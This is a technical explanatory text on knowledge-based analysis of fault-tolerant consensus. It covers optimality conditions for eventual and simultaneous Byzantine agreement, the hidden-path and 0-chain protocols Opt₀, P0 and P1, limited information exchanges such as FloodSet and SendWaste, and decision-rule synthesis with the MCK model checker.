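In run a of the example, process 3 has seen only 0s at time 1, but it did not hear from process 1. It therefore cannot rule out run b, in which ∃0 is not continual common knowledge in N₁, so the condition for deciding 0 fails. Suppose that a protocol Q dominates the 1-first protocol and lets process 3 decide 0 at this point. We can assume that Q is also a full-information protocol, so every process has the same local states as in the 1-first protocol, and only the decisions can differ.

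1. Process 3 has the same local state at time 1 in run b, so it decides 0 there too.
2. Under the 1-first protocol, process 2 decides at time 1 in run b. Under Q it must also decide by then, and by agreement it must choose 0.
3. Process 2 has the same local state at time 1 in run c, so it has decided 0 there as well.
4. Under the 1-first protocol, process 1 decides at time 0 in run c. It must do the same under Q, and by agreement it must choose 0.
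5. Process 1 has the same local state at time 0 in run d, so it decides 0 there, although all processes started with 1.

This violates validity, so Q cannot exist. The same argument works for any chain of links through N₁ that ends in a run where no process started with 0. A chain for SBA stays at one time because all processes decide together, but in EBA the argument has to move to the time when the next process is committed to a decision. The links have to go through processes that decide 1 in the original protocol, because dominance then forces them to have decided by the same time in Q.

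If a protocol satisfies both conditions of the theorem, any earlier decision would lead to a contradiction of this kind. No other EBA protocol can strictly dominate it, so it is optimal.

The theorem can be used to test a given protocol, but it does not directly provide a way to design one. In SBA, the condition C∃v depends only on the inputs, the failures and the messages, so it determines a single earliest decision time for each run. In EBA, the condition for deciding either value depends on when the other processes decide the opposite value. These conditions have many solutions, including optimal protocols that favour 0 and others that favour 1.

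### Making any protocol optimal in two steps

Halpern, Moses and Waarts also showed that every EBA protocol P has an optimal protocol that dominates it, and gave a two-step construction for finding one. The construction starts with a full-information version of P that makes the same decisions at the same times.

1. Let each undecided process decide 0 as soon as Bᵢ(∃0 ∧ C□₁∃0) holds, where N₁ contains the nonfaulty processes that decide 1 in P. If this condition does not hold, the process decides 1 when P tells it to.
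2. Do the same for 1. Each undecided process decides 1 as soon as Bᵢ(∃1 ∧ C□₀∃1) holds, where N₀ now comes from the protocol that step 1 produced. Otherwise, it decides 0 when that protocol tells it to.

Step 1 moves some decisions on 0 earlier without causing nonfaulty processes to disagree. Suppose that a nonfaulty process i decides 0 in some run of the new protocol, so that ∃0 and C□₁∃0 both hold in that run. Let j be a nonfaulty process that decides 1 in the same run of P. When j is about to decide, it belongs to N₁, so every run that j considers possible and in which j is nonfaulty is one link away from the actual run. Since C□₁∃0 holds in the actual run, both ∃0 and C□₁∃0 hold in all those runs. Process j therefore passes the test for 0 and decides 0 instead of 1.

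So when C□₁∃0 holds, all the nonfaulty processes that would have decided 1 can safely switch to 0, and each of them will know this by the time it has to decide. The new protocol also satisfies validity, and no nonfaulty process decides later than it did in P. The same argument applies to step 2.

We need not repeat step 1 after step 2. Step 2 can make more processes decide 1, or make them decide it earlier, but it never removes a nonfaulty process that decided 1 before. A larger N₁ allows more chains, so the condition for deciding 0 cannot become easier to satisfy. Removing decisions on 0 does not make the condition for deciding 1 easier to satisfy either. If a chain refutes ∃1 before step 2, no nonfaulty process on the chain passes the new test for 1, so all the links remain.

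The construction can speed up even a very slow protocol. Suppose that failures are crashes and that all processes wait until time t + 1, then decide 1 if they have seen a 1 and 0 otherwise. All survivors have the same information about the initial values by then. If a nonfaulty process has seen a 0, every process that would have decided 1 will therefore know about this 0 too, and can switch. Step 1 thus lets a process decide 0 as soon as it sees a 0, which gives the 0-first protocol. Step 2 then moves up the decisions on 1. With t = 10 and no failures, the decision times are:

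| Protocol | All start with 0 | Some start with 0, others with 1 | All start with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 for those that start with 0, 1 for the others | 11 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 for those that start with 0, 1 for the others | 1 |

When the inputs are mixed, the processes decide 1 under the original protocol but 0 after step 1. Dominance compares only the times of decisions, so an improved protocol may choose a different value. The result also depends on the order of the steps, because moving up the decisions on 1 first would turn the same slow protocol into a protocol that favours 1.

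Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Good, Better, Best!*, explain the second step of this example without using continual common knowledge. They fix the rule that a process decides 0 as soon as it knows that some process started with 0. A process can then decide 1 once it knows that no correct process will ever learn of a 0. If it decided earlier, then in some possible run a correct process would learn of a 0 and decide 0. This is the case of the theorem in which N₀ is always empty.

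### The cost of the test

Continual common knowledge is computable in these systems, but no efficient general test for it is known. Castañeda and colleagues note that in the protocols the construction produces, each process must perform an exponential-time computation in every round, although polynomial memory is enough. The process must search for chains that run through many possible runs, with links at different times.

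Halpern, Moses and Waarts did not apply their two-step construction to an actual protocol. They separately presented a simple protocol for crash failures and argued that it was optimal, but Castañeda and colleagues found an error in the proof and a protocol that strictly dominates their protocol. The error does not affect the theorem or the construction. Halpern, Moses and Waarts also left open whether any optimal EBA protocol for omission failures could run in polynomial time, and no one answered that question for more than twenty years.

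## Which eventual agreement protocols cannot be improved?

The general condition for an optimal protocol for eventual Byzantine agreement (EBA) relies on continual common knowledge, which is slow to test for. Researchers have since found optimal protocols with much simpler tests, first for crash failures and then for sending-omission failures.

### A rule for each value

For crash failures, Castañeda and colleagues start from two facts that must hold whenever a process decides v:

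- Some process started with v.
- No process that is still running has decided the other value or is deciding it now.

The second fact is necessary because a running process may never crash. Suppose process i decides 1 although a running process j has decided 0. Then in some possible run that is identical so far, neither process ever crashes, so two nonfaulty processes disagree. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, i must *know* both facts when it decides.

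Their protocol, Opt₀, favours 0. Every process sends everything it knows in each round, and an undecided process i applies two rules:

1. If i knows that some process started with 0, it decides 0.
2. Otherwise, if i knows that no running process knows of a 0, it decides 1.

The second rule is safe because only running processes can report a 0, so if none of them knows of one now, no process will ever learn of one.

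To prove that Opt₀ is optimal, suppose that some EBA protocol Q dominates it. We can assume that Q also sends full information. We first show, by induction on time, that a process decides 0 under Q exactly when it first learns of a 0.

- A process that starts with 0 decides at time 0 under Opt₀, so it must also do so under Q. It knows only its own value, so by validity it decides 0.
- Suppose i first learns of a 0 at time m, from process j. Then j knew of the 0 at time m−1 and, by the induction hypothesis, had already decided 0. As far as i can tell, neither of them will ever crash, so i cannot decide 1 at time m or earlier. It also cannot decide 0 before it learns of a 0. But Q dominates Opt₀, so i must decide by time m. It therefore decides 0 at time m.

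Under Q, the running processes that have decided 0 are therefore exactly those that know of a 0. So a process can decide 1 only if it knows that no running process knows of a 0, and under Opt₀ it decides 1 as soon as it knows this. Q therefore never decides earlier than Opt₀. The proof does not need continual common knowledge.

### Hidden paths

To apply the second rule, a process needs a test on its own local state. Castañeda and colleagues base this test on what the process might have missed. The state of process j at time k is *hidden* from process i at time m if

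- no chain of messages has brought that state to i, and
- i has no proof that j crashed before time k, such as a report that j's round k message failed to reach someone.

A hidden path is a sequence of processes j₀, j₁, …, jₘ, one for each time from 0 to m, such that the state of each jₖ at time k is hidden from process i at time m.

Suppose there are five processes, at most three of which may crash, and all start with the value 1. Process 1 crashes in round 1 and process 2 crashes in round 2, each before sending anything in that round. The table shows what process 5 knows at time 2 about the state of each process at each time.

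| Process | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **hidden** | crashed | crashed |
| 2 | seen | **hidden** | crashed |
| 3 | seen | seen | **hidden** |
| 4 | seen | seen | hidden |
| 5 | seen | seen | seen |

Every column contains a hidden state, so there is a hidden path:

process 1 at time 0 —(round 1)→ process 2 at time 1 —(round 2)→ process 3 at time 2

Process 5 cannot rule out a run in which process 1 started with 0 and sent that value only to process 2 before crashing, and process 2 sent it only to process 3 before crashing. Process 5 receives the same messages in that run, but process 3 decides 0 at time 2, so process 5 cannot safely decide 1.

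The same construction works for any hidden path. We change the initial value of j₀ to 0 and let each process on the path send its last message only to the next process on the path. Process i cannot distinguish the new run from the original, and the new run has no more crashes. The last process on the path now knows of a 0, so i cannot rule out that some running process does.

Conversely, suppose that i knows of no 0 and that at some time k no state is hidden from it. Then i has seen the states of all the processes that were running at time k. None of them knew of a 0, because otherwise i would know of it too. No process can therefore have learned of a 0 after time k. So a process that knows of no 0 can decide 1 exactly when there is no hidden path.

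In the example, process 5 hears from processes 3 and 4 in round 3. At time 3, it has seen the time 2 states of all the processes that were still running then. It will never learn process 1's initial value, but the path now has a gap at time 2, so process 5 decides 1.

Hidden paths also explain why Opt₀ always decides by time f + 1 if f processes crash. If there is a hidden path at time m, then for every k < m, process i did not hear from jₖ in round k+1, so jₖ must have crashed. From then on i knows about the crash, so jₖ cannot appear on the path again. A hidden path at time m therefore requires m different crashed processes, so with only f crashes there can be none at time f + 1.

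The test requires each process to report only whether it has seen a 0 and when other processes crashed. Over a whole run, a process sends every other process on the order of f log n bits.

### Three rounds instead of t + 1

A process passes the usual early-stopping test when it hears from the same processes in two consecutive rounds. No state from the previous time is then hidden from it, so Opt₀ decides at least as early as a protocol that uses this test. Opt₀ can be much faster, because it also uses what the other processes report.

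Castañeda and colleagues show this with a run in which n = 12, t = 10, all processes start with 1, and some of them crash.

| Round | Crashes | Messages that still get out in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | process 1 | none |
| 2 | process 2 | only the one to process 12 |
| 2 | process 3 | all except the one to process 12 |
| 3 | none | |
| 4 to 10 | one process per round, from process 4 to process 10 | none |

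Every process notices one new absence in each round up to round 10. All except process 12 miss process 1 in round 1, process 2 in round 2, process 3 in round 3, and so on. Process 12 misses process 3 before process 2. Under the early-stopping rule, no process can decide before time 11.

Under Opt₀, all running processes decide 1 at time 3. In round 3, they hear from processes 11 and 12. Process 12 has seen process 2's state at time 1, and process 11 has seen process 3's. Everyone also knows that process 1 had crashed by then, so no state at time 1 is hidden. Such a run exists whenever 3 ≤ t ≤ n − 2, and in that run Opt₀ decides after three rounds instead of t + 1.

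In the same run, Opt₀ beats the simple protocol that Halpern, Moses and Waarts had believed to be optimal. That protocol has the same rule for deciding 0, but a process decides 1 only if it knows that all processes started with 1 or it passes the early-stopping test. Castañeda and colleagues traced the error in the optimality proof to a false induction step that the proof does not spell out.

### Hidden paths in other agreement problems

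Opt₀ decides 0 even if only one process started with 0, as long as that value reaches a process that survives. Swapping the two values gives an equally one-sided protocol that favours 1. Castañeda and colleagues also give an optimal protocol that favours the majority:

1. If a process knows that at least half of all initial values are 0, it decides 0.
2. If it knows that more than half are 1, it decides 1.
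3. Otherwise, it waits until there is no hidden path, then decides the value that is more common among those it has seen, or 0 if there is a tie.

This protocol also decides by time f + 1. If more than half of the processes are nonfaulty and start with v, no process decides the other value. None of the three protocols dominates another.

Uniform consensus, which also binds processes that crash after deciding, needs a stricter rule for 0. A process that starts with 0 cannot decide immediately, because it might crash before telling anyone. It must first know that some *nonfaulty* process knows of a 0. There are two ways to find this out:

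- The process already knew of the 0 one round earlier. It has since sent the news to everyone, including at least one nonfaulty process.
- The process knows of d crashes and hears from t − d others that they knew of the 0 one round earlier. Together with the process itself, that makes t − d + 1 processes, and at most t − d of them can be faulty.

A process still decides 1 when it knows of no 0 and there is no hidden path. The resulting protocol is optimal for uniform consensus and decides by time f + 2. In some runs it decides after one round, while the fastest earlier protocol takes t + 1 rounds.

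Hidden paths also help in k-set consensus, where the nonfaulty processes may decide on up to k different values. In the protocol that Castañeda and colleagues presented in 2013, a process that sees any of the values 0 to k − 1 decides on the smallest of these it has seen. Otherwise, it waits until fewer than k disjoint hidden paths remain, and then decides on the smallest value it has seen. When k = 1, this protocol is Opt₀. *Unbeatable Set Consensus via Topological and Combinatorial Reasoning* (2016) also uses hidden paths in a protocol for uniform set consensus, which beats all previously known ones.

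### Why news of a 0 is not enough under omissions

If sending omissions are possible, no correct protocol can let every undecided process decide 0 as soon as it hears of a 0. Alpturer and colleagues prove this with two runs.

Suppose there are at least three processes. Process 1 is faulty and never sends anything, while the others are nonfaulty and start with 1. The others cannot rule out that process 1 also started with 1, so they must eventually decide 1. Let process 2 be one of the first to do so, at time m. Then m cannot be 0, because at time 0 process 2 cannot rule out that process 3 started with 0, in which case process 3 would decide 0 immediately.

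Suppose instead that process 1 started with 0 and that exactly one of its messages gets through, to process 3 in round m. Process 2 has not detected this change by time m, so it still decides 1. Process 3, which has not yet decided, learns of the 0 at time m and decides 0. Processes 2 and 3 are both nonfaulty, so the protocol violates agreement.

With crash failures, process 2 can avoid this danger by waiting, because a process that stops sending messages never resumes. Waiting does not help with omission failures, because a faulty process can deliver old information to a single recipient after any number of silent rounds.

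### 0-chains and the program P0

The solution is to ignore news of a 0 that arrives late. Alpturer and colleagues define a 0-chain of length m as a sequence of different processes i₀, i₁, …, iₘ such that

- i₀ starts with 0,
- each iₖ first decides 0 at time k, and
- each iₖ after the first knows at time k that iₖ₋₁ has just decided 0.

A 0-chain has to reach a new process in every round. If process 1 decides 0 at time 0 but its first message gets through only in round 5, the recipient learns of a 0 without receiving a 0-chain.

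Their knowledge-based program P0 uses this idea. At each time, an undecided process i does the following:

1. If i started with 0 or knows that some process has just decided 0, it decides 0.
2. Otherwise, if i knows that no process is deciding 0 now, it decides 1.
3. Otherwise, it waits.

To check agreement, suppose a nonfaulty process i decides 0 at time a and a nonfaulty process j decides 1 at time b. If a < b, i's message reaches j by time a + 1, so j decides 0 at that time unless it has already decided. This contradicts its decision on 1 at time b. If a ≥ b, i is at the end of a 0-chain, and some process on that chain decides 0 at time b, so j could not have known at time b that no process was deciding 0.

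As in the 0-first protocol, all nonfaulty processes decide by time t + 1, because any chain of t + 1 processes includes a nonfaulty one that tells everyone.

Under crash failures, a process can learn of a 0 only through a 0-chain, so P0 is essentially Opt₀. Under omission failures, P0 is always correct. It is optimal for some protocols with small messages, but not when processes send everything they know.

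### Ten silent processes

Alpturer and colleagues show this with an example in which n = 20, t = 10 and all processes start with 1. Processes 1 to 10 are faulty and never send anything, and the other ten are nonfaulty.

Under P0, process 11 cannot rule out that the silent processes are communicating with each other. Process 1 might have started with 0 and told only process 2, which told only process 3, and so on. In that case process 10 decides 0 at time 9 and might tell process 12 in round 10. Process 12 would then decide 0 at time 10, and process 11 would not hear of it until round 11. Process 11 therefore cannot decide 1 until time 11, in round 12.

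(If the ten processes had crashed in round 1 instead, they could not have passed anything on after that round. Opt₀ would then decide at time 2.)

But the nonfaulty processes know much more than this rule uses:

- At time 1, each of them has missed messages from ten processes and therefore knows exactly who is faulty. This is not yet common knowledge, because process 11 cannot rule out that process 1's message reached process 12.
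- In round 2, they tell each other what they know. At time 2, it is common knowledge among them who is faulty, that none of them has decided 0, and that some process started with 1.

All ten can now safely decide 1, and they do so in round 3. A 0-chain may still exist among the faulty processes, but the nonfaulty ones can disregard it together. Even if process 12 receives a 0-chain in round 2, it can decide 1 because it knows that the others are doing the same.

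### Two extra tests

The program P1 adds this possibility to P0. An undecided process i first applies two new tests:

1. If i knows that the nonfaulty processes have common knowledge that a particular set of t processes is faulty, that no nonfaulty process has decided 1, and that some process started with 0, then i decides 0.
2. If i knows that the same holds with 0 and 1 swapped, it decides 1.

If neither test succeeds, i applies the rules of P0.

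If the common knowledge exists, every nonfaulty process knows that it does, so all those that are still undecided decide together. Any that decided earlier chose the same value. If both tests succeed at once, everyone decides 0, because all processes apply the tests in the same order. The new tests must come before the rules of P0, or process 12 in the example might decide 0 while the others decide 1.

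An optimal full-information protocol must use such tests. If the condition in one of them held while some nonfaulty process remained undecided, we could change the protocol so that all undecided nonfaulty processes decide at that point. The new protocol would still be correct and would strictly dominate the old one.

### Why P1 is optimal

To prove that P1 never waits unnecessarily, Alpturer and colleagues use the theorem of Halpern, Moses and Waarts on continual common knowledge. They must show that the theorem's condition for deciding 0 fails whenever P1 makes a nonfaulty process wait. This requires a chain of runs that ends in a run where all processes start with 1, and each link must go through a nonfaulty process that decides 1.

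If i is still waiting, the nonfaulty processes do not have common knowledge of t faulty processes. Alpturer and colleagues show that i must then consider a run possible in which some process k counts as faulty but never loses a message. No process can tell k from a nonfaulty one, so we can treat k as nonfaulty and make another process faulty in its place.

In this run, a nonfaulty process j decides 1 at time m, while i and k are still undecided. Suppose first that no process has decided 0 after time m − 3. We can then move the situation one round earlier:

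1. Make i faulty instead of k, and remove i's round m message to k. Process j notices nothing. Process k has heard from everyone except i, so it decides 1 at time m. A 0-chain could have escaped its notice only by passing through two different processes in the last two rounds, and k is missing only one.
2. Let i receive every message sent to it in round m − 1. Process k cannot notice, because i's next message does not reach it. Process i now has enough information to decide 1 at time m − 1.
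3. Restore i's message to k, and make k the faulty process again. Process j notices nothing.

Now a nonfaulty process decides 1 at time m − 1, and k is again a spare failure. We repeat these steps until time 1. A process that decides 1 at time 1 has seen no 0, so it cannot rule out that all processes started with 1, which completes the chain.

If some process has decided 0 more recently, extra steps first remove that decision. A similar chain through processes that decide 0 ends in a run where all processes start with 0, so process i could not have decided 1 earlier either.

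### Running P1 in polynomial time

P1 uses only knowledge and ordinary common knowledge, and a process can check both with its communication graph.

The common-knowledge tests are easy because common knowledge of t faulty processes depends on what the nonfaulty processes knew one round earlier. If n − t ≥ 2, they have this common knowledge at time m if and only if they could have named t faulty processes at time m − 1 by pooling their information. In that case, they tell each other everything in round m. Since at most t processes can be faulty, each then knows that the others are nonfaulty and have received the same reports. If they could not have named all t, a nonfaulty process that discovers the last faulty process in round m cannot be sure that the others have discovered it too.

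To apply the test for value v at time m, process i therefore looks at the processes it does not know to be faulty and checks three things:

- whether, between them, they knew of t faulty processes at time m − 1,
- whether none of them has decided the other value, and
- whether at least one of them knew at time m − 1 that some process had started with v.

To apply the first rule of P0, process i checks whether it has just received a message from a process that decided 0 at the previous time. It can work out the sender's decision from the sender's local state.

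The second rule of P0 requires i to rule out a 0-chain that is still growing. Let ℓ be the last time at which i knows that a 0-chain reached a process, or −1 if it knows of none. The chain may still be growing if i can find a different process for each time from ℓ + 1 to m that could have continued it. A process is a candidate for time k if i has no information about its state at time k or later, and it was undecided when i last had news of it. It is enough to count candidates. If for every k from ℓ + 1 to m there are at least k − ℓ of them, i must wait, and otherwise it can decide 1. This condition plays the same role as a hidden path under crash failures. (The definition printed in the paper's appendix has the two outcomes of this test reversed.)

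In the example with ten silent processes, ℓ is −1, so a chain needs eleven candidates by time 10. At time 10, process 11 has not yet heard what the other nonfaulty processes know at that time, so there are enough candidates. At time 11 it has heard from all of them, and only the ten silent processes remain as candidates. It can therefore rule out a 0-chain, but under P1 it decided nine rounds earlier.

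All these checks take polynomial time, so P1 is an optimal EBA protocol for omission failures that runs in polynomial time. Halpern, Moses and Waarts had left open in 2001 whether such a protocol exists. The proof covers only sending omissions. In their 2023 conference slides, Alpturer and colleagues list the search for other optimal protocols under omissions as further work.

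## How much is lost when processes send less than everything they know?

P1 runs in polynomial time, but in every round each process has to send everything it has recorded. The compact communication graph can grow to the order of n²t bits. Over t + 1 rounds, n processes each send it to all the others, so a run can take on the order of n⁴t² bits. Under general omissions, processes with full information also have to do NP-hard computations. Practical protocols therefore send less, and may have to decide later as a result.

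### Separating messages from decisions

To study this trade-off, Alpturer and colleagues split a protocol into an information exchange and a decision rule. The exchange specifies, for each process:

- its possible local states, including the initial ones,
- which message it sends to each process, given its local state and what it is doing in that round, and
- its next local state, given its current state, its action and the messages it receives.

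The decision rule assigns one of three actions to each local state: decide 0, decide 1 or do nothing. A correct rule is optimal (or an optimum) *relative to an exchange* if it is optimal (or an optimum) among the correct rules for that exchange.

The messages a process sends may depend on its actions. For example, it may announce its decision, or fall silent after deciding. Two decision rules can therefore produce different messages even with the same information-exchange protocol.

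### Two small exchanges for eventual agreement

For eventual Byzantine agreement (EBA) with sending omissions, Alpturer and colleagues study two exchanges that are much smaller than full information.

In the **minimal exchange**, a process sends everyone a single bit when it decides, giving the value it chose, and is otherwise silent. It records only the time, its initial value, its own decision and whether it has just heard of another process's decision. Processes follow the 0-first protocol, which is far from optimal among all EBA protocols, since they take until time t + 1 to decide if they all start with 1. But no correct rule that uses the same messages strictly dominates it. Silence is normal in this exchange, so a process cannot tell whether the others are undecided or faulty.

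In the **basic exchange**, an undecided process that started with 1 also sends a message reporting this in every round. Each process counts how many of these messages it received in the latest round, including its own. The rule for deciding 0 stays the same, but a process can now decide 1 at time m if it counted more than n − m such messages, or if it has just received a message that another process decided 1.

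The threshold comes from 0-chains, which are sequences of processes that pass on a decision of 0, one per round. If a 0-chain reaches some process at time m, then m other processes in the chain have already decided 0. Those m processes don't send the message "I started with 1" in round m, so at most n − m processes do. If more than n − m processes send it, no process is deciding 0 at time m.

If all processes start with 1 and f of them never send anything, the others count n − f messages in every round. They decide at time f + 1, the first time m at which n − f is greater than n − m.

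### When P0 is optimal

Both rules implement P0, the knowledge-based program in which a process decides 1 once it knows that no process is deciding 0. P0 is correct for every exchange that lets processes recognise each other's decisions. Alpturer and colleagues prove that it is also optimal relative to any exchange that meets a *safety condition*, which has two parts:

1. If process i has received no 0-chain, it considers it possible that all processes started with 1.
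2. If i is undecided and cannot rule out that some process is deciding 0, it considers possible a run in which i is nonfaulty and a *nonfaulty* process j is deciding 0. After time 0, j must in turn consider it possible that j itself is nonfaulty and another nonfaulty process decided 0 one round earlier.

To see why this is enough, suppose a rule Q for the same exchange strictly dominates P0. Until the first time the two rules' decisions differ, each process has the same local state under Q as under P0.

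If i decides 0 at this time under Q but not under P0, then i has received no 0-chain. All processes may then have started with 1, so deciding 0 could violate validity.

If i decides 1 under Q but not under P0, then i considers it possible that both i and j are nonfaulty and that j is deciding 0 under P0. Because Q dominates P0, j must also decide by that time under Q, and by agreement it must choose 1. But j cannot rule out that another nonfaulty process decided 0 one round earlier, in which case j's choice of 1 would violate agreement. At time 0, j knows only its own initial value of 0, so validity rules out deciding 1.

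The minimal and basic exchanges meet the safety condition if n − t ≥ 2. The full-information exchange does not, because a process can learn of an old 0 without receiving a 0-chain. In the two smaller exchanges, no process learns who is faulty, so the extra tests in P1 never succeed and P1 makes the same decisions as P0.

### What the extra bits buy

The table compares the three exchanges. A decision in round m + 1 is a decision at time m.

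| | Minimal | Basic | Full information (P1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits sent in a run | n² in total | at most of the order of n²t | of the order of n⁴t² |
| Last decision, no failures, some process starts with 0 | round 2 | round 2 | round 2 |
| Last decision, no failures, all start with 1 | round t + 2 | round 2 | round 2 |

For n = 20 and t = 10, the minimal exchange uses 400 bits. Ignoring constant factors, the basic exchange uses up to 4,000 bits and the full-information exchange uses 16 million. Yet when there are no failures, processes never decide earlier with full information than with the basic exchange.

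When there are no failures, the basic exchange improves on the minimal one only if all processes start with 1. Alpturer and colleagues point out that if all combinations of initial values are equally likely, this happens with probability 1/2ⁿ for n processes, or less than one in a million for 20 processes. In practice, however, processes may usually agree from the start. If they usually all start with 1, a designer could swap the roles of 0 and 1 so that they decide immediately in that case.

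Failures can make the difference much larger. In the earlier example with ten silent processes, P1 with full information decides in round 3, while both smaller exchanges don't decide until round 12. Alpturer and colleagues still conjecture that the basic exchange may not be much worse than full information in runs with failures. The formula f + 1 makes this plausible when few processes fail, since a single silent process delays the others by only one round.

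### Simultaneous agreement and messages that reveal decisions

For simultaneous Byzantine agreement (SBA), the knowledge-based program that tests for common knowledge is an optimum when processes send everything they know. Van der Meyden proved that when they send less, whether the program is still an optimum depends on what their messages reveal about decisions.

**Messages independent of decisions.** Suppose each local state has two separate parts. The message memory depends only on the messages received, and the process uses only this part to choose what to send. The action memory records whether the process has decided. If failures cannot corrupt the action memory or mix up the two parts, the program is an *optimum* relative to the exchange. The usual omission models meet this requirement because they never corrupt local states.

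The proof resembles the one for full information. Processes send the same messages in corresponding runs whichever decision rule they use. A chain of runs that refutes common knowledge under the program therefore also refutes it under any other rule. So if the processes can decide under another rule, they can also decide under the program.

Some protocols send messages that reveal that a process has decided, but not which value. Many early-stopping protocols do this, because a process stops sending once it has decided. For these protocols, van der Meyden proves only that the program is *optimal*. A rule that dominates the program can never decide earlier. As long as the two have decided at the same times, all messages and local states are the same, even if the decided values differ. The dominating rule's next decision then requires common knowledge that also makes the program decide.

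This argument does not cover a rule that decides later than the program in some runs, because the rule's messages may then differ from the program's. Such a rule can decide earlier than the program in other runs. Van der Meyden's comparison also counts the decision times of faulty processes, which is important.

### A faulty process that helps by waiting

Van der Meyden gives an example with four processes, up to three of which may have sending omissions. In each round, an undecided process sends the values it has just learned and the set of processes it knows to be faulty. A process that is deciding or has decided sends an empty message, which shows only that it is still sending. If a message is missing, the receiver marks the sender as faulty. Processes also send messages to themselves, so they can discover their own failures.

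In round 1, the messages from processes 1, 2 and 3 to process 1 get lost. Nothing else goes wrong in the run. Process 1 therefore knows at time 1 that processes 1, 2 and 3 are faulty. Process 4 is the only nonfaulty process, but it has received every message sent to it and does not know of any failure.

We can compare two decision rules. The first implements the knowledge-based program. Under the second, a process decides only at time t + 1 = 4 or when it knows that all the other processes are faulty.

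| | Knowledge-based program | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 in round 2 | knows it is faulty, so it decides and sends an empty message | does not decide, and reports that 1, 2 and 3 are faulty |
| Process 4 at time 2 | has seen no sign of failure | knows that all the others are faulty |
| Process 4 decides | in round 4 at the earliest | in round 3 |

Process 1 decides early under the program because it knows it is faulty. Deciding early does no harm when processes send everything they know, but here process 1's decision replaces the report that process 4 needs.

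The program is therefore not an optimum for this exchange, even if we compare only the decision times of nonfaulty processes. The waiting rule does not dominate the program either, because process 1 decides later under that rule.

A program that avoids this problem would have to specify when a faulty process should wait. The process would need to compare how soon the others could decide if it decided now with how soon they could decide if it waited. Van der Meyden notes that such a program would have to refer to the future and to hypothetical actions, so it might not have a unique implementation.

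### How much to send when processes crash

*Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) gives the earliest possible SBA decision times for several exchanges under crash failures. None of these exchanges reveals anything about decisions, so the program gives an optimum for each.

Let M be the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1. This is the earliest possible decision time in a run without failures. The exchanges are:

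- **FloodSet**, from a textbook by Nancy Lynch: in every round, each process sends the set of initial values it has seen.
- **Counting FloodSet:** processes send the same messages, but each also counts how many messages it missed in the latest round. Another version keeps the counts from all rounds.
- **Vectorized FloodSet**, from a protocol by Michel Raynal: processes also record who started with which value, and send each such fact only once, immediately after learning it.
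- **SendWaste**, a new exchange: each process sends the values it has seen and a single number, its estimate of the waste.

The waste W measures how far the number of discovered crashes gets ahead of the number of rounds. The table gives the earliest time m at which each exchange allows a decision, and includes Dwork and Moses's protocol for comparison. The figures for resource use are orders of magnitude per process, with any number up to n counted as a single unit.

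| Exchange | Decision possible when | Message size | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | m ≥ M | 1 | n |
| Counting FloodSet | m ≥ M, or no other process sent a message this round | 1 | n |
| Vectorized FloodSet | m > M − max(1, β), where β is the number of initial values still unknown | n | n² |
| SendWaste | m ≥ M − d, where d is the estimate of the waste | 1 | n |
| Dwork and Moses | m ≥ M − W | t | nt |

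(The condition for Vectorized FloodSet applies from time 1, since no process has heard from anyone at time 0.)

Lynch's and Raynal's protocols both wait until time t + 1. FloodSet can decide earlier only if t = n − 1. In that case, by time n − 1, either some round has been clean or one process has crashed in each round, leaving a single survivor. Vectorized FloodSet can save more time because every process sends its value in round 1, so a missing value reveals a crash.

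### Why private counts do not help

Counts of missing messages help in EBA because the early-stopping test compares two consecutive rounds. In SBA, they save no time unless only one process is left.

Alpturer, van der Meyden and colleagues prove this with a chain of runs in *Optimality of Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement with Limited Information Exchange*. They consider two survivors, i and j, in a run where some processes crash in round 1 without reaching i.

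1. Process i cannot tell whether their round 1 messages reached j, so we let j receive all of them.
2. Process j then cannot tell whether these processes crashed in round 1 or only in round 2, after sending to i. We let them crash in round 2.
3. Process i has now received all messages in both rounds. For all it knows, the crashes happened in round 3, after messages to j.

Each further step in the chain postpones the crashes by another round, until none has happened by the time in question. Every run with two survivors is therefore connected to a failure-free run, in which no process can decide before time M. The chain depends on i and j never sending each other their counts.

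In SendWaste, processes do share this information. After round m, each process subtracts m from the number of messages it missed in that round. Its estimate d is the largest result it has calculated or received from another process, or 0 if none is positive.

The following examples show the decision times in three runs with n = 12 and t = 5, so M = 6. The only crashes are those listed.

| Crashes | FloodSet and Counting FloodSet | Vectorized FloodSet | SendWaste | Dwork and Moses |
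|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five processes crash in round 1 before sending anything | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Five processes crash in round 2 before sending anything in that round | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Three processes crash in round 1, each failing to reach a different survivor | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the last run, the survivors together know of three crashes at time 1, so W is 2. But no survivor has missed more than one message, so all estimates are still 0. In round 2 every survivor misses three messages, so its estimate rises to 3 − 2 = 1.

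SendWaste never decides more than one round later than Dwork and Moses's protocol. If the survivors together know of F crashes at time m, each survivor misses at least F messages in round m + 1, because crashed processes stay silent. The estimate therefore reaches at least F − (m + 1), which is one less than the excess at time m. Under crash failures, adding one number to each message saves almost as much time as sending full information.

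The 2025 results use a slightly different specification, in which a process may repeat its decision in later rounds. This keeps decisions out of the local state and simplifies the comparison. Alpturer and colleagues conjecture that the protocols remain optimum if each process records its decision and decides only once.

### Letting a computer find the decision rule

Each of these exchanges required its own proof. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* investigates how much of this work a computer can do. A model checker is a program that determines whether a formula holds in every possible run of a finite system. The paper uses MCK, a model checker whose formulas can refer to knowledge and common knowledge as well as time.

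MCK can check whether a protocol decides as soon as the processes have the required knowledge. It can also synthesise a decision rule from a knowledge-based program. The user writes the program with gaps in place of the knowledge tests, and MCK fills each gap with a concrete test on the local state. In these models a local state contains only the time and the current values of the process's variables, which guarantees that the program has exactly one implementation.

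For FloodSet with three processes and at most one crash, MCK generated decision tests that never pass at time 1. At time 2, the test for deciding v was whether the process had seen v. This matches the known rule, under which processes decide at time t + 1, here 2.

The published protocols were correct but sometimes decided later than their messages required. With up to two crashes among three processes, MCK found that the processes already had the required common knowledge at time 2, so they didn't need to wait until t + 1 = 3. It also found that in Counting FloodSet, a process that hears from nobody else can decide early, and it found no benefit from remembering the previous count. These findings suggested general rules, which Alpturer and colleagues proved by hand for any number of processes.

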